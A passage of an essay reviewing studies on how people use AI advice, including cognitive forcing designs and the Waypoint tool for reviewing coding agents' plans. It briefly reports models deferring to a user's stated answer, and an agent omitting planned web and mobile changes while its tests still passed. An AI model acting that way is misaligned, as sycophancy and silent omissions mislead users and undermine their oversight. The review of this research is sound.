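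H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. d′ measures how well the person tells real themes from false ones, and c measures how much evidence they want before saying yes. Suppose one person accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones, while another accepts 93% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling real themes from false ones. But c is 0 for the first person and about −0.5 for the second, because the second wants less evidence before saying yes.

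All three groups that saw a recommendation had a significantly lower c than the group with no help. The drop was largest, 0.34, when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group that saw only evidence did not differ significantly from the group with no help. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and warn that it could lead an investigator to accuse innocent people.

But the baseline c in their analysis was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. A drop of 0.34 brings them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse, and neither matters in a word puzzle. Their claim that experts are just as susceptible is also weak. It rests on finding that c did not differ for people who knew more about the task. This doesn't show that recommendations affected them as much as everyone else.

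The accuracy of advice may matter more than how it is presented. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted 20 short news items into three categories. Participants chose a category and then received one of three kinds of help: a recommendation with reasons, evidence for and against every category, or arguments against their own choice. The software was right either 90% or 65% of the time, and participants knew which. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 80% of the time.

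With the 90% software, people were most accurate when it just gave a recommendation. With the 65% software, people who received evidence for and against each category were the most accurate, but their lead was significant only over people who faced counterarguments. They also accepted wrong advice significantly less often than people who received recommendations. The evidence was words highlighted by older text classifiers, so a current model's written arguments might work better, or might persuade people of the wrong answer.

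People can also stick with their first impression when they are given only evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff made time-critical decisions with help from an AI system. A summary of the patient's information improved their decisions when it came with a recommendation, but a summary alone did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. Participants often reconsidered their first decision when a recommendation conflicted with it. A verdict can therefore make people rethink a decision they have already made, especially when they have little time to look for contrary evidence.

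### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a recommendation is most useful as a challenge, people could decide first and consult the model afterwards. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with the reverse in a randomized trial with 70 American physicians. A customized GPT-4 gave its opinion either at the start of each case or after the physician had answered. When it gave its opinion second, it also summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

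Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the answer-first group scored before consulting the model. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), though that difference was not significant. Nearly all the physicians in both groups enjoyed using the model and said they would use it at work.

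The model alone scored at least as well as either group (87% in the paper's results, 90% in its abstract). Relying early on an adviser that good does little harm, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the adviser is often wrong.

In the same study, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they influenced it anyway. Other models have gone along with a user's stated leaning when giving advice. Someone can get a more independent second opinion by writing down their own answer first and showing it to the model only after it has replied.

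Deciding before seeing the model's advice worked well in a trial of difficult kidney cases, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). Of 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, 53 gave their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answers. Their final top three included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% for the 44 participants without AI help. The two groups took about the same time.

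The doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis, and abandoned only 1 of 69 right answers. That is a far better ratio of corrections to new errors than most models achieve when they reconsider their own answers, probably because the suggestions gave the doctors new information. However, the 69 seem to include every right first answer, and GPT-5 presumably agreed with many of them, so the result is weak evidence that doctors can resist bad advice.

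They also rejected a lot of good advice. More than half of the correctable errors remained, and GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Before seeing the suggestion, participants in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without help. They may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise, or the groups may have differed by chance.

A model can also respond to a person's reasoning instead of their answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people choose investments for an imaginary cautious investor, using two assistants in turn. One recommended funds. The other asked for a written rationale and inserted comments pointing out gaps. The commenting assistant led to slightly better portfolios and fitted better with people's own thinking, but it took more effort and gave them fewer new ideas. Nearly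 everyone in Miller's audience had chosen Prudence, but these participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred, perhaps because people like the idea of a questioning adviser more than they like answering the questions.

### Considerations that people ignore or trust too much

In a November 2026 study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, by Maier, Wong and colleagues, participants decided how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers and justified their recommendations more often. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ between the three groups. No donation is objectively correct, so ignoring the advice was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the study shows that people can find well-justified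 advice convincing without acting on it, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the advice helped.

Showing people considerations can also increase their trust without improving their judgment. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI system's answers. Some had only the source document, and others also had supporting information from one of two automated tools. Those whose tool was a language model worked faster than those with the other tool, and were more inclined to accept and trust the AI's answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

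Being able to read the underlying evidence may protect people from persuasive but misleading explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and the model's level of certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, and everyone could click to read two passages of evidence. The explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants' accounts suggest that they often used the passages to catch misleading explanations.

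According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. By that standard, an assistant diagnosing the slow web page should show the log of 101 queries before it discusses tradeoffs at length, because a programmer can check the log in seconds.

### Steps that force people to reflect

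Designers can also make people think before they continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. One of their three designs made people decide before seeing a recommendation. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations.

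However, Miller notes that people did not perform significantly better overall and liked these designs least. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that performance did not improve because the forced steps also made people rely less on correct advice. The steps worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard, who probably need them least. In a later test described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forced steps did not reduce the participants' bias, particularly among those who enjoy thinking hard less.

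Forced reflection might be better suited to plans, which give people specific steps to question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final opinion, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed. A second group had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

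The group that named assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group that answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt. The prompts did not noticeably change how demanding the tasks felt. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It ranks the assumptions group as the least accurate, significantly below the group with no prompt. But it exactly reverses the first analysis's order of all four groups, and it also reverses which tasks were harder. This suggests that the researchers may have accidentally coded wrong feedback as right in the second analysis. If so, the assumptions group was actually more accurate than the group with no prompt.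 Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment supports asking about assumptions over asking what-if questions, but not over giving no prompt.

A coding assistant can make users think by withholding the answer. Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, tested an assistant that offers only concepts and questions. Nineteen students solved one problem alone, a second with the assistant and a third alone. The novices improved considerably, but practice may explain the gain, because all three problems covered the same topic and no students used an ordinary assistant for comparison.

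### Reviewing an agent's plan

Developers who use plan mode do a task like the one Ghosh and colleagues' participants did, and they often rush it. For *WAYPOINT* (November 2026), Felder, Cena and Chen first interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six described skimming or hurrying through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

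The researchers built Waypoint to direct the developer's attention to the parts of a plan that matter. The agent must list its assumptions with the evidence for each, the alternatives it rejected, and the checks that will show whether each stage is complete. Routine details go into expandable sections. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a check, then send the plan back for revision.

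Sixteen programmers, most with five years' experience or less, each planned two features for a bookmark manager they had never seen. They used Waypoint for one and the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and later implemented all 32 plans without supervision.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
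| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Finished features that passed every test | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

With Waypoint, participants paid more attention to the software's behavior and less to the plan's layout. They did not report a significantly higher workload, even though reviewing took more than twice as long. Participants still reviewed selectively, and in seven of the 32 sessions the participant requested nothing.

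Agents working from Waypoint plans carried out 31 of the 33 participant requests that the researchers could trace, compared with 11 of 18 for agents working from ordinary plans. Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence for each check as it works, so the difference may not be due to better review. Implementing the Waypoint plans also took longer (21.7 minutes compared with 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 compared with $3.29).

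The tests can't show whether careful review led to better software, because 16 additional implementations built without a plan also passed. One feature built from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

Participants' understanding did not measurably improve either. Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly. With three questions per task and so few people, the quiz could have missed a real improvement. But participants became more willing to let the agent proceed and did not show that they understood more, which would also happen if a well-organized plan simply looked more trustworthy. Felder and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. To test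 whether people understand the plan better or only trust it more, researchers could put a false assumption in each plan, as Ghosh and colleagues did with errors in writing plans, and count how many developers reject it.
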